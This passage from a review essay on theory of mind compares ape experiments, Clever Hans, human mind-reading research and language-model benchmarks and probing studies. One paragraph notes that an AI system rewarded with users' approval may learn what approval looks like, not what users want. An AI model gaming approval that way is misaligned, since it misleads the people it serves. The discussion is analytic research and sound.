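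More controls don't remove the problem. In one, researchers let a dominant chimpanzee watch the food being hidden, then replaced him with another who had not been there. The low-ranking chimpanzee could handle this too by keeping track of who had been present. Povinelli and Vonk thought chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what will happen next, rather than learning each response by rote.

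Krupenye and colleagues conceded that a rule that people look for things where they last saw them could also explain their result. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina (2015) defended the mind-reading hypothesis, arguing that the experiments support it, while the rival explanations are possible but lack evidence of their own.

The two accounts make the same prediction when the ape has learned a rule for the situation, so the dispute affects how accurate we should expect the ape to be only when it has had no chance to learn one. Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment of that kind, adapted from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and can't see, then puts on a blue one and can. Afterwards she meets two people wearing the buckets. If she begs for food from the one in blue, she can't be following a rule about how people in blue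 buckets behave, because she has never seen any before.

This design became known as the goggles test. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined it with the eye-tracking videos in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*. They gave 47 apes a few minutes with a cloth-covered barrier. For about half of them the cloth was opaque, and for the others it was a mesh they could see through up close. The two barriers looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man sees an object go into a box and hides behind the barrier while someone moves the object and then takes it away. Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object. Those that had seen through it divided their time about equally between the boxes, as we would expect if they thought he had watched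 someone take the object away.

The evidence is thin, partly because only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box. The difference appeared in how long they looked (p = 0.033) but not in where they looked first. Several laboratories have also failed to get the expected result from human adults and infants with this version of the looking test. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that the apes may have used a more elaborate rule, learning only that the barrier blocks a line of sight and then applying what they already knew about lines of sight. Other goggles tests have had mixed results. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person whose visor they knew to be transparent, but they did use what they knew about a screen when stealing food from a competitor. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative result for dogs.

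The goggles test is also easier for a modeller that resembles its target. The ape gets the right answer by assuming that the man's eyes work like its own, which they do. If the figure behind the barrier were a robot with radar that passes through cloth, the same assumption would lead the ape to expect a mistake the robot would not make. So an ape could pass the test and still be unable to model a mind with different senses.

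Researchers would have trouble giving a language model a goggles test. Povinelli and Vonk require that the subject has never seen how others behave in connection with the cue, but a language model has read about people in blindfolds, behind curtains and with buckets on their heads. Their objection is harder to answer for a language model than for an ape, because the model has had the chance to learn far more rules. To meet the requirement, an experimenter would have to invent a cue that appears in no text and let the model discover the cue's effect for itself.

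### Bonobos with an ignorant partner

In most of these experiments the ape only watches or competes. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes would tell a person something the person did not know. Each of three male bonobos sat across a table from a human partner, with three upturned cups between them. A second experimenter hid food under one of the cups while the bonobo watched. During the hiding, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups, and in half of the critical trials it had a window that let the partner see. The experimenter then removed the barrier, and the partner spent ten seconds looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was. The bonobo got the food if the partner found it.

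Each bonobo had 24 trials with a partner who had seen the food and 24 with a partner who had not. The bonobos pointed sooner and more often for the uninformed partner. Their odds of pointing for the informed partner were about 29% of their odds for the uninformed one. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees and was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that the effect held in at least two of the three animals.

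Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, proposes that rewards explain when the bonobos pointed. Before the test, the bonobos had learned that a partner who watched the food being hidden would hand it over without any pointing. The trials with a window were nearly the same as this training, so the bonobos had no need to point. When the partner had not seen the food, a bonobo that did nothing got it only about a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no evidence of learning during the test, but that doesn't rule out habits formed before it. In Tauzin's earlier experiments, which had more participants and gave them no practice, apes and human infants could both adjust their pointing, but only the infants did so to help someone who was ignorant or mistaken.

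In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) raise the possibility that the bonobos pointed because they had no expectation about what their partner would do, rather than because they understood that he was ignorant. They compare this to a prisoner in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but will still bang on the glass and point to the key. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone cannot rule this out, though they think other studies of apes make it less likely.

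With three cups, a modeller that knows its target is guessing and a modeller that knows nothing about its target would both give each cup a one-in-three chance. Only the first would expect the target to look for information, and be surprised if the target picked the right one of fifty hiding places at the first try. Royka and Santos want apes tested on expectations like these. An AI system that gives equal odds to everything a confused user might do next may likewise have modelled the confusion or have no model of the user, and its score on that one prediction would be the same either way.

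### Clever Hans

An animal can also predict people well without understanding what they are thinking. In the early 1900s a retired teacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, found that the questioner's posture and expression changed slightly as the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped when he saw the change. Von Osten did not know he was giving these signals. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and the horse could see him, and 6% when von Osten did not know it.

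Hans had learned to tell when a person was waiting for another tap and when they had seen enough, which was sufficient in nearly every situation he met. He didn't need to understand that the person was thinking of a number. More trials of the usual sort would never have exposed this, because the questioner knew the answer in all of them. Pfungst exposed it only by running trials in which the questioner didn't know the correct answer.

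Of the animal cases, Clever Hans probably applies most directly to machines, because it needs only a learner, a reward, and a visible sign that goes with the reward. An AI system rewarded with its users' approval can similarly learn what approval looks like without learning what the users want. Language models also take shortcuts in written tests of theory of mind. But a modern AI system has many more signs to learn from than Hans did, so its performance may not collapse as completely when one is missing.

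### People reading other animals

Hans's audiences saw a horse give correct answers and wrongly concluded that he had reached them as a person would. This was anthropomorphism, the projection of human traits onto something that isn't human. But people don't always misread other species, and they interpret the gestures of our nearest relatives fairly well.

Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, showed people online videos of chimpanzees and bonobos and asked what each gesture meant. Each video showed a single gesture, with everything before and after it cut out, and people chose from four possible meanings. A long, loud scratch, for instance, is a request for grooming. The analysis covered 5,656 people who completed all 20 videos and had never worked with primates. They chose correctly 52.1% of the time, or 57.3% if they also read a line about what was going on.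 Guessing would give 25%.

The participants who finished may not have been typical, because about 11,000 others gave up. Those who finished also failed on one gesture, shaking an object, which an ape may use to ask for sex or grooming, or to make another ape go away. Graham and Hobaiter defined a gesture's correct meaning by what made the ape stop gesturing. If it stopped once its partner began to groom it, the gesture meant "groom me". The participants were therefore predicting what would satisfy the ape, which they could do without knowing anything about its thoughts.

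Researchers don't yet know why people can understand these gestures. We may have inherited the ability from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees and bonobos, or we may work out the meanings because we have similar bodies and social goals. Some gestures also look like the requested action, as when one ape pushes another in the direction it wants the other to go. All of these explanations depend on similarity. An AI system could learn the gestures from labelled videos, but it would not have the head start that let untrained people guess right half the time. People have no such head start with AI systems either. We understand the words a language model writes, but we did not evolve an intuition for what happens inside it when it writes them.

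Povinelli and Vonk think that people misread even chimpanzees, and can hardly avoid it. They suggest that our ancestors, like other apes, could sort and predict behaviour before they had any idea of mental states, and that humans later evolved a second system that explains the same behaviour in terms of thoughts and wishes. If so, chimpanzees would behave in many of the ways we do, and our second system would lead us to attribute thoughts and wishes to them every time, whether or not they had them. Apes' similarity to us makes their behaviour easy to predict, but it would also make us too confident about why they act as they do.

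A dog that gives a "guilty look" beside a chewed shoe may feel guilty, but it may also be responding to its owner's face and voice, as the horse Clever Hans responded to his questioners. The owner can't tell which by watching the dog more closely, because the chewed shoe and the angry owner nearly always come together. A researcher could test the two explanations separately by having owners scold dogs that had done nothing wrong.

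People can also make the opposite error, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", by refusing to see humanlike traits in animals that have them. De Waal's side argues that because humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, the simplest assumption when they behave alike is that similar processes are at work. Povinelli and Vonk reply that close relatives can differ in important abilities, citing bats, some of which navigate by echoes while their nearest living relatives do not. This shows that a uniquely human theory of mind is possible, but it doesn't make one likely. Avoiding both errors requires looking, case by case, for situations in which the humanlike explanation and the simpler one predict different things.

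The argument from ancestry does not apply to AI systems. A language model behaves like a person because its developers trained it on human writing, and that training would lead it to write humanlike sentences whether or not its internal processes were humanlike. Anthropomorphism is therefore a greater danger with language models than with apes. Anthropodenial is still possible, because imitating human writing closely enough may require some of the processes people use to produce it.

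### People who differ from one another

People also often have to understand someone who thinks quite differently from them. Psychologists long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a failure to understand others. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed instead that the failure is mutual, and called this the double empathy problem. On this view, non-autistic people are just as poor at reading autistic people, but nobody counts their difficulty as a disability because they are the majority.

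The idea predicts that two autistic people, or two non-autistic people, should understand each other better than a mixed pair. Experiments on how well people pass on information have not consistently supported this, so it is not an established law that similar minds understand each other best. Practice may also matter. An autistic person deals with non-autistic people every day, while many non-autistic people rarely meet someone they know is autistic, so one side may understand the other better even though the difference between them is the same in both directions. The imbalance between people and language models is more extreme. A model is trained on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, while most of its users know little about how it works. If practice matters as much as similarity, the model could understand its users much better than they understand it.

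The psychologists Jane Conway, Caroline Catmur and Geoffrey Bird have a theory of what that practice teaches. In their Mind-space theory, people picture minds as points in a space whose dimensions are the ways minds vary, such as how cautious or intelligent someone is. To read a person accurately, an observer has to know how minds are spread out in this space and where that person lies in it.

The hundred people who faced the $5 gamble show why both are necessary. The modeller that predicted "five out of ten" for everybody knew the average but could not tell people apart. Another modeller might correctly identify someone as one of the forty cautious people, who took the sure money nine times out of ten, but believe that cautious people take it only six times. Its prediction for that person would be off by three.

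Knowing which traits go together helps the modeller work out which group a person belongs to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of the forty cautious people check a restaurant bill before paying, but only 20% of the forty bold people do. Leaving aside the twenty in the middle, a person who checks the bill has a 75% chance of being cautious. Since the cautious people took the sure money nine times and the bold people took it once, the modeller should now expect about seven sure choices from this person instead of five. If the person is cautious, the error has fallen from four to two, although the modeller has never seen this person gamble.

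Mind-space therefore predicts that people who know more about how traits vary and go together will be better at reading individuals. Testing this requires real people who have reported what they were thinking, because a fictional character has no mind to locate in the space. Sarah's test with the woman and the girl was an early attempt at something similar in an ape, since it tested whether she would attribute different levels of ability to two people. Sarah lacked experience with children, so she would have known little about that part of the space.

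The theory applies to machines better than the work on apes does, because it doesn't assume that the modeller and the target are alike. A language model could learn from human writing how people vary, and might represent this variation more accurately than any one person does. But however well it has learned the space of human minds, a few short messages may not be enough to locate a particular user in it. Other AI systems are harder to model because they vary in ways that people do not. For example, two copies of a model may share every memory up to this morning and none since, which no human trait corresponds to. A modeller whose space contains only human dimensions would have to place such a system at the nearest human point, and would then expect it to behave like a person at that point.

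The modeller need not wish the target well. After the first test with Keith and Bill, Premack and Woodruff had Sarah choose, for each video of Bill, between a success, a mishap that could happen on that problem, and a mishap from a different problem. She picked a mishap ten times out of twelve, and nine of those matched the problem in the video. She apparently recognised what Bill was trying to do and preferred to see him fail. Premack and Woodruff add that she might not have chosen to harm him in reality.

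Some people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions and little guilt or concern for others, are known for manipulating people. This suggests that understanding others doesn't depend on sharing their feelings. But manipulation can succeed without an accurate model of the other person's mind. A swindler may have learned only that flattery followed by a deadline gets people to sign, so Povinelli's objection applies to the swindler's behavior as much as to a chimpanzee's.

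How much it helps to resemble the other mind also depends on what the modeller has to predict. A modeller only needs to know what someone saw to predict that they will look for their keys where they left them. Having felt shame helps in predicting that someone will be too ashamed to ask for help, and a person who has never felt it would need to learn what shame makes people do by watching others.

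Psychopathy is only a partial guide to AI systems. People with psychopathy have still been hungry, angry and bored, and can draw on those experiences to predict other people. Even if they read others perfectly, this would show only that accurate modelling doesn't require concern for the person being modelled. An AI system may have no feelings of any kind, and evidence from psychopathy can't show whether accurate modelling is possible without them.

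## Question-based tests of theory of mind in language models

Researchers can ask a language model what someone believes, which they cannot do with an ape. Most tests of theory of mind in language models therefore consist of a short story and a few questions about it. Many of the stories come from child psychology, where the classic test is the false-belief task.

### The false-belief task

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a sandwich on the table while Anne watches. Sally leaves the room, and Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. The tester then asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The first question checks that the reader has followed the story. To answer the second, the reader has to notice that Sally did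 not see the sandwich move, and predict from her outdated belief that she will look on the table. A reader who projects their own knowledge onto Sally will say she will look under the couch.

A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Suppose Sally secretly watches through the window while Anne moves the sandwich from the table to under the couch. Anne doesn't know that Sally saw her. If the tester asks where Anne thinks Sally will look, the right answer is the table, although Sally will look under the couch. Testers can add more layers, for example by asking where Sally thinks Anne expects her to look.

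In another version, the unexpected-contents task, a character finds a closed bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. The reader, who knows about the popcorn, has to say what the character thinks is inside.

In the standard Sally-Anne story, the right answer is always the place where the object was first, so a model could pass the test by naming that place and ignoring Sally. Testers can catch this by adding a story in which Sally stays and watches the object being moved, where the same rule gives the wrong answer.

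### The early dispute

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of task to 11 language models. According to Hu and colleagues, the best model, GPT-4, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded either that theory of mind had emerged by itself in language models or that the classic tasks do not measure it.

Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's co-authors, then showed that small changes to the unexpected-contents story could make the models fail. For example, if the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn despite the label. People would presumably find such changes trivial. Natalie Shapira and colleagues found similar failures across a wider set of tasks and suggested that the models relied on shallow shortcuts, as the horse Clever Hans did.

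In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on a broader set of tests. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Llama 2, a weaker model, outperformed people only at recognising a faux pas, as Cuzzolin notes. All of these results come from models that are now several generations old.

### Newer and harder questions

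Current models answer most of the classic questions correctly. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned 46 kinds of psychological test into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 22 models. Guessing would score 25%. Llama 2 models from 2023 answered 45–55% correctly, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, answered more than 80% correctly. On the kinds of question that earlier benchmarks had used, average scores were between 90% and 100%, so those questions can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Scores were about 15 points lower for second-order false beliefs than for first-order ones.

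Models did worst on questions about what another person can perceive. The median score was about 20%, below chance, although the human annotators all agreed on the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children master late, but 62% on an easier task about whether a character knows something from having seen it. Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn about minds from patterns in language, while children start from perception. This is plausible, since people write about feelings far more often than about who can see what from where.

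The benchmark may explain part of the pattern. Tong and colleagues built one of the perspective-taking tasks by putting new nouns into five templates, so a single misunderstanding could cause wrong answers to many questions. GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the stories, working from human examples, which may have made them easier for that model. The results also don't show how ordinary people would score, because the only human figure is how often annotators agreed with one another.

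*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on parts of nine benchmarks. It scored 81.5% on the CogToM questions, about the same as the best models of late 2025. On Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs nested several layers deep and offers 15 possible answers, it scored only 64.9%, though this was far above guessing and the best result of the 12 models tested.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning often doesn't help models with nested beliefs. Models trained to reason before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models without that training, and pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason for longer lowered their scores. But DeepSeek-R1 did much better on Hi-ToM when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so some of its errors came from the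 test's format rather than from difficulty tracking beliefs.

### From belief to behaviour

A modeller that knows what someone believes should be able to predict what they will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about the story, each with two possible answers:

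- Is Mary aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories leave out that Mary can't see the mould, so the reader has to infer it from knowing that nobody can see into a Pringles can. Gu and colleagues later added newer models, including GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models they tested. Guessing would give 50%.

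| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All five models almost always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould, but they did much worse at predicting what she would do. GPT-4o's score of 15% on a question with two answers is too low to come from guessing. It was reliably judging Mary as if she had the same information it had, which is projection. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control because of the snake, which the neighbour couldn't have known about.

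Models may do this because they learned from stories. Writers seldom mention mould or a snake unless a character is going to find it, so a model that has learned how stories continue might expect Mary to discover the mould even though a real shopper would not. The judgement question is also somewhat ambiguous, because a reader could take "reasonable" to mean that buying the chips turned out well. That ambiguity would not explain the errors about behaviour, and Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three questions more consistently than models did.

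Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question greatly improved its scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. With the reminder, GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. The models could often make the prediction when reminded of Mary's ignorance, but they did not supply that information themselves.

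Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked more closely at whether such models lack an ability or fail to use it. They tested three small models that anyone can download. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding brief training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model a worked example instead raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had a general understanding of ignorance and was only failing to use it, the example should have helped with both questions. Saxena and colleagues therefore conclude that standard testing understates what models can do, but not that the models had all the necessary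 knowledge from the start.

The gap has not shrunk steadily as models have become more capable. GPT-5 is newer than o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 but did worse than both at predicting behaviour. There is little evidence on later models. Chung and colleagues measured 49.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna on a selection of SimpleToM questions, without separating the three types, while GPT-5 averaged 67.7% on the full set. These figures are hard to compare, because Chung and colleagues also measured 55.2% for the much older GPT-3.5, more than twice Gu and colleagues' figure. The selection of questions or the way researchers pose them evidently affects scores a lot.

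### Predicting real conversations

Gu and colleagues used language models to write their stories, while *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations in which people counselled, comforted or tried to persuade one another. In one task, a model reads part of a conversation and has to pick the right description of a speaker's mental state from four options. In the other, it is given only a description of what the speaker believes, wants, intends, feels and knows, and how much they trust the other person. It has to pick which of four continuations fits that description.

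Most of the 14 models scored above 80% on the first task, naming mental states, and near or below the 25% expected from guessing on the second, forecasting. GPT-5 scored 93–95% on the first and 15–17% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with 98–99% and 80–87%. The two models were about equally good at naming mental states, so that ability can't explain their difference in forecasting.

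GPT-5 scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on the second task, so something about the wrong options must have led it to choose them. GPT-4o had written these options to resemble the right one closely, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of its style may remain. When they replaced the wrong options with pieces of unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored above 90% in two of the three kinds of conversation. It could identify what a conversation was about, but not which of several similar replies a person in that state of mind would give.

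Yadav and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro had memorised the answers by changing the mental states so that none of the continuations fitted, and adding the option "none of the above". Gemini chose it 80–95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small model Mistral 24B chose it 97–99% of the time after scoring under 8% on the original questions. A model that picks "none of the above" whenever it is unsure would do well on this test.

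The comparison with people is also weak. Untrained participants scored 24–32% on the first task, no better than guessing, which Yadav and colleagues attribute partly to wandering attention. A professional counsellor answered all 20 questions of the second type correctly, while one of the paper's authors and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16. An expert can therefore solve these questions, but two people and 20 questions are too few to measure the gap between models and people.

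Some tests combine questions with action. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models control agents in a simulated house, then asked what each agent knew about the others. On the hard half of the tasks, Gemini Pro answered 63% of the questions about knowledge correctly but completed only 7% of the tasks. But on the easier half, five of the seven models did at least as well at acting as at answering, so the ability to state a belief does not always come before the ability to act on it.

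### What a correct answer shows

Hu and colleagues trace much of the early dispute to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches those answers by the same computation. Kosinski and Strachan's evidence was about the answers and Ullman and Shapira's was about the computation, so all of them could be right.

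Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer who has heard of the test could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but this would not show that people pass in the same way. Likewise, a language model's success on the Sally-Anne task does not show how it got the answer.

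Scores can also be misleading because developers may use published test questions to update their models, which raises scores without changing the underlying computation. Scores on trick questions can be too low, because a model might overlook a detail or reason badly in general even though it understands that people can be mistaken.

How a system computes its answers affects how far its success will generalise to new stories. A system that had memorised the answers to a thousand stories would fail on one that was really new.

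Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make a different objection in *Position*. They argue that most benchmarks test only whether a model can predict someone, which they call literal theory of mind, when what matters in practice is whether it adapts its behaviour to that person, which they call functional theory of mind. We assume that people who can do the first will also do the second. Riemer and colleagues had language models play rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves and could have won nearly every round by acting on its predictions, but it scored barely better than random play.

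Riemer and colleagues require only that a model adapt to its partner, whether or not it explicitly represents the partner's mind. Their standard therefore differs from both standards that Hu and colleagues describe. A model could adapt well to a partner without computing beliefs, or compute beliefs as people do and then ignore them when it acts. A high score on story questions directly shows only that the model's answers match the ones people consider correct.

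### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. As a language model processes a story, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula for reading some fact from those numbers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as

score = Wh + b

where h is the list of activations, W is a set of weights and b is a constant. To build a probe for false beliefs, a researcher runs the model on many stories and adjusts the weights until the score is high when the character's belief is true and low when it is false. If the probe then works on new stories, the activations must contain information that goes with the character's belief.

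*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes that could do this for two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, though their accuracy varied between models and tasks. The models' activations favoured the belief of an all-knowing observer over that of the character in the story. This fits the errors on SimpleToM, where models often predicted behaviour from the facts instead of from what the character knew. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the method to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video. Many of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input, also carried information about whether the main character's belief was true.

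A successful probe does not prove that the model represents a character's belief. In a false-belief story, the character is mistaken because they missed some event, so the probe may be detecting only that they missed it. The probe might also be computing part of the answer itself. In the Mistral-7B study, accuracy rose when a small neural network replaced the linear formula, but a more powerful probe can also work out things that the model never did.

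A probe that finds information about a character's beliefs in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. SimpleToM gives good reason for caution, because a model that can correctly say that Mary doesn't know about the mould may still predict that she will report it. To find out whether the information affects the answer, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activations from the pattern for "Sally saw the move" to the pattern for "Sally did not see it". If the model then changes its answer from the couch to the table, it was using that information.

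*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism called the lookback, in which the model retrieves information from earlier in the story when it needs it. Such a mechanism would explain how a model gets from the story to its answer, which a probe can't do. Povinelli and Vonk's objection would still apply, however, because a model that looks up where the sandwich was when Sally was last in the room might still be following a rule about behaviour.

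### Whose minds the stories describe

The stories in SimpleToM and CogToM are about ordinary people, and human annotators made the final decision on which answers were right. SimpleToM includes a story only if three annotators judged every part of it valid. A model can therefore get a perfect score by sharing people's expectations of one another. Those expectations are sometimes wrong, as when people expect others to reason more logically than they do. If a question involved such a case and the annotators made the same mistake, the test would mark a correct answer wrong.

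The characters also have no individuality. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report in *ToM4AI 2026* that Geoffrey Bird, one of the psychologists behind the Mind-space theory, urged computer scientists at a workshop to abandon inadequate tests. Bird thinks the core of theory of mind is understanding how a person's traits carry over from one situation to another. The question about Mary can be answered without knowing her traits, because almost anyone who couldn't see the mould would buy the chips, so a model can get it right without being able to tell a cautious shopper from a careless one.

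Success on these stories is even weaker evidence that a model can predict minds that work differently from ours. If a dog takes Sally's place, it won't see Anne move the sandwich either, but it will probably smell the sandwich and go straight to the couch. A household robot that receives pictures from a camera in the room will go there too. An AI system that loses its memory whenever it leaves the room won't look for the sandwich, because it no longer knows there was one. Anne does the same thing each time, but the right answer depends on how the character gets information and how long it keeps it, which readers can take for granted when the character is human. A model that had learned only how people behave might answer "the table" in all four cases and be right only about Sally.

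## How well AI predicts what people choose, play and find hard

In most question-based tests of theory of mind, human annotators decided which answers were right. Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by comparing a model's predictions with what people did in surveys, experiments, chess games and exams. These comparisons also test more directly whether capable systems predict people better.

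### Surveys and experiments

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 language models that shared a design and a source of training text. Training them took between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations, which is very little by current standards. The models had to predict three things:

- how groups of people in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey
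- what individuals chose in Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments
- how Americans in a long-running study answered in 2019, given their answers since 1986

The measure was loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to what people actually did.

Loss fell steadily as computing power rose. Computing power alone explained 97% of the variance in loss on the psychology experiments, 88% on the long-running study and 85% on the survey. These percentages measure how well a model's loss could be predicted from the computing power that went into it, not how many of people's choices the model predicted correctly.

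Ziems and colleagues used 35 larger models to estimate how many more correct predictions a lower loss would bring. These models had up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On one experiment, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and the researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much computing power. On the long-running study, the best model predicted 65% of answers, and the researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much. These estimates extend a trend far beyond the small models that established it. By the same method, 83 times the computing power would bring the error in predicting survey answers from Myanmar close to zero. With even more computing power, the trend line would fall below zero, which is impossible for this measure, so progress must slow at some point. It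 had already slowed in SimBench, a 2025 comparison of 45 models that Ziems and colleagues cite, where smaller models improved steadily with size but larger ones showed diminishing returns.

General capability helped more with some populations than with others. Overall benchmark performance explained 60% of the differences in how well models predicted Canadians' survey answers, but only 6% for Pakistanis. This link was stronger for regions whose big cities appeared more often in a sample of training text, which fits Li and Teng's argument that a model can have an excellent average score and still poorly predict people who are rarely described. Models that did well on tests of everyday common sense also tended to predict Canadians well, while programming scores were a poorer guide.

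For about a third of the psychology experiments, scale alone seemed unlikely to improve predictions. In one, the payouts of different options were related, so people could learn about one option by trying another. Loss there did not fall at all as computing power rose. In seven others, including one on risky choices, lower loss was only weakly linked to getting more predictions right. Ziems and colleagues suggest that risky choices are hard to predict partly because people's appetite for risk changes from one session to the next. If so, the noise ceiling is low, and even a perfect modeller would not score much higher.

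The models might also have failed because they had never seen such experiments. To test this, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and tested them on five of the hardest tasks. Larger models now did better on one task, in which people differed in how they valued future rewards. On the other four, including those on risk and on related payouts, the largest models still had no clear advantage over the smallest, although they clearly did better on two easier tasks after the same training. This is fairly good evidence that the small models' failures weren't due to their size, but it doesn't rule out that much larger models would do better.

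### Training on human choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues had already used Psych-101 to train Centaur (2025), a language model specialised in predicting human choices. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur often outperforms models that psychologists built for a single task. Critics, including Bowers and others cited by Ziems and colleagues, object that language models often behave in ways that human cognitive limits would rule out. A model can therefore match people's choices in an experiment without using the same process to make them.

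Asano and colleagues tested how well such training generalizes. They collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, who each completed several of 12 tasks, and trained their own versions of Centaur for comparison. On bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, Centaur had a lower loss than Qwen3-8B, a general model without such training (0.86 against 0.93). But it did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B on choices involving risk or delay (1.07 against 1.03) and on tasks about categories and estimates (0.86 against 0.84). Bandit tasks make up 44% of Psych-101, Centaur's training data, so Centaur may have learned mostly about that kind of choice.

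Psych-101 also doesn't record when the same person took part in two experiments, so Centaur could not learn how someone's behaviour in one relates to their behaviour in the other. Asano and colleagues trained a new model, Cross-Centaur, to predict this, for example how a person would play a bandit task given how they had divided money with a stranger. Cross-Centaur had a lower loss than Centaur in every comparison, including with people it had not seen in training. The advantage depended on seeing the same person's earlier behaviour, so the model was using evidence about the individual as well as people in general.

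This is close to what Geoffrey Bird wanted tests of theory of mind to measure, but the gains were small. When Cross-Centaur predicted bandit choices from a different kind of task, its loss was 0.79, compared with 0.83 for Centaur. Model size made even less difference. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did about as well as the 8-billion one.

### The rationality error

Models also systematically overestimate how rationally people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five language models from 2024 predicted choices between gambles like the $5 one. The study compared the models' predictions with people's real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. It also compared both with the rule of always taking the option with the higher expected value (average payoff). The models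 answered immediately in some runs and wrote out a chain of thought first in others.

The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement in rank order. Liu and colleagues did not run Claude 3 Opus without a chain of thought.

| Model | With real choices, immediate answer | With real choices, chain of thought | With expected value, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
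| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

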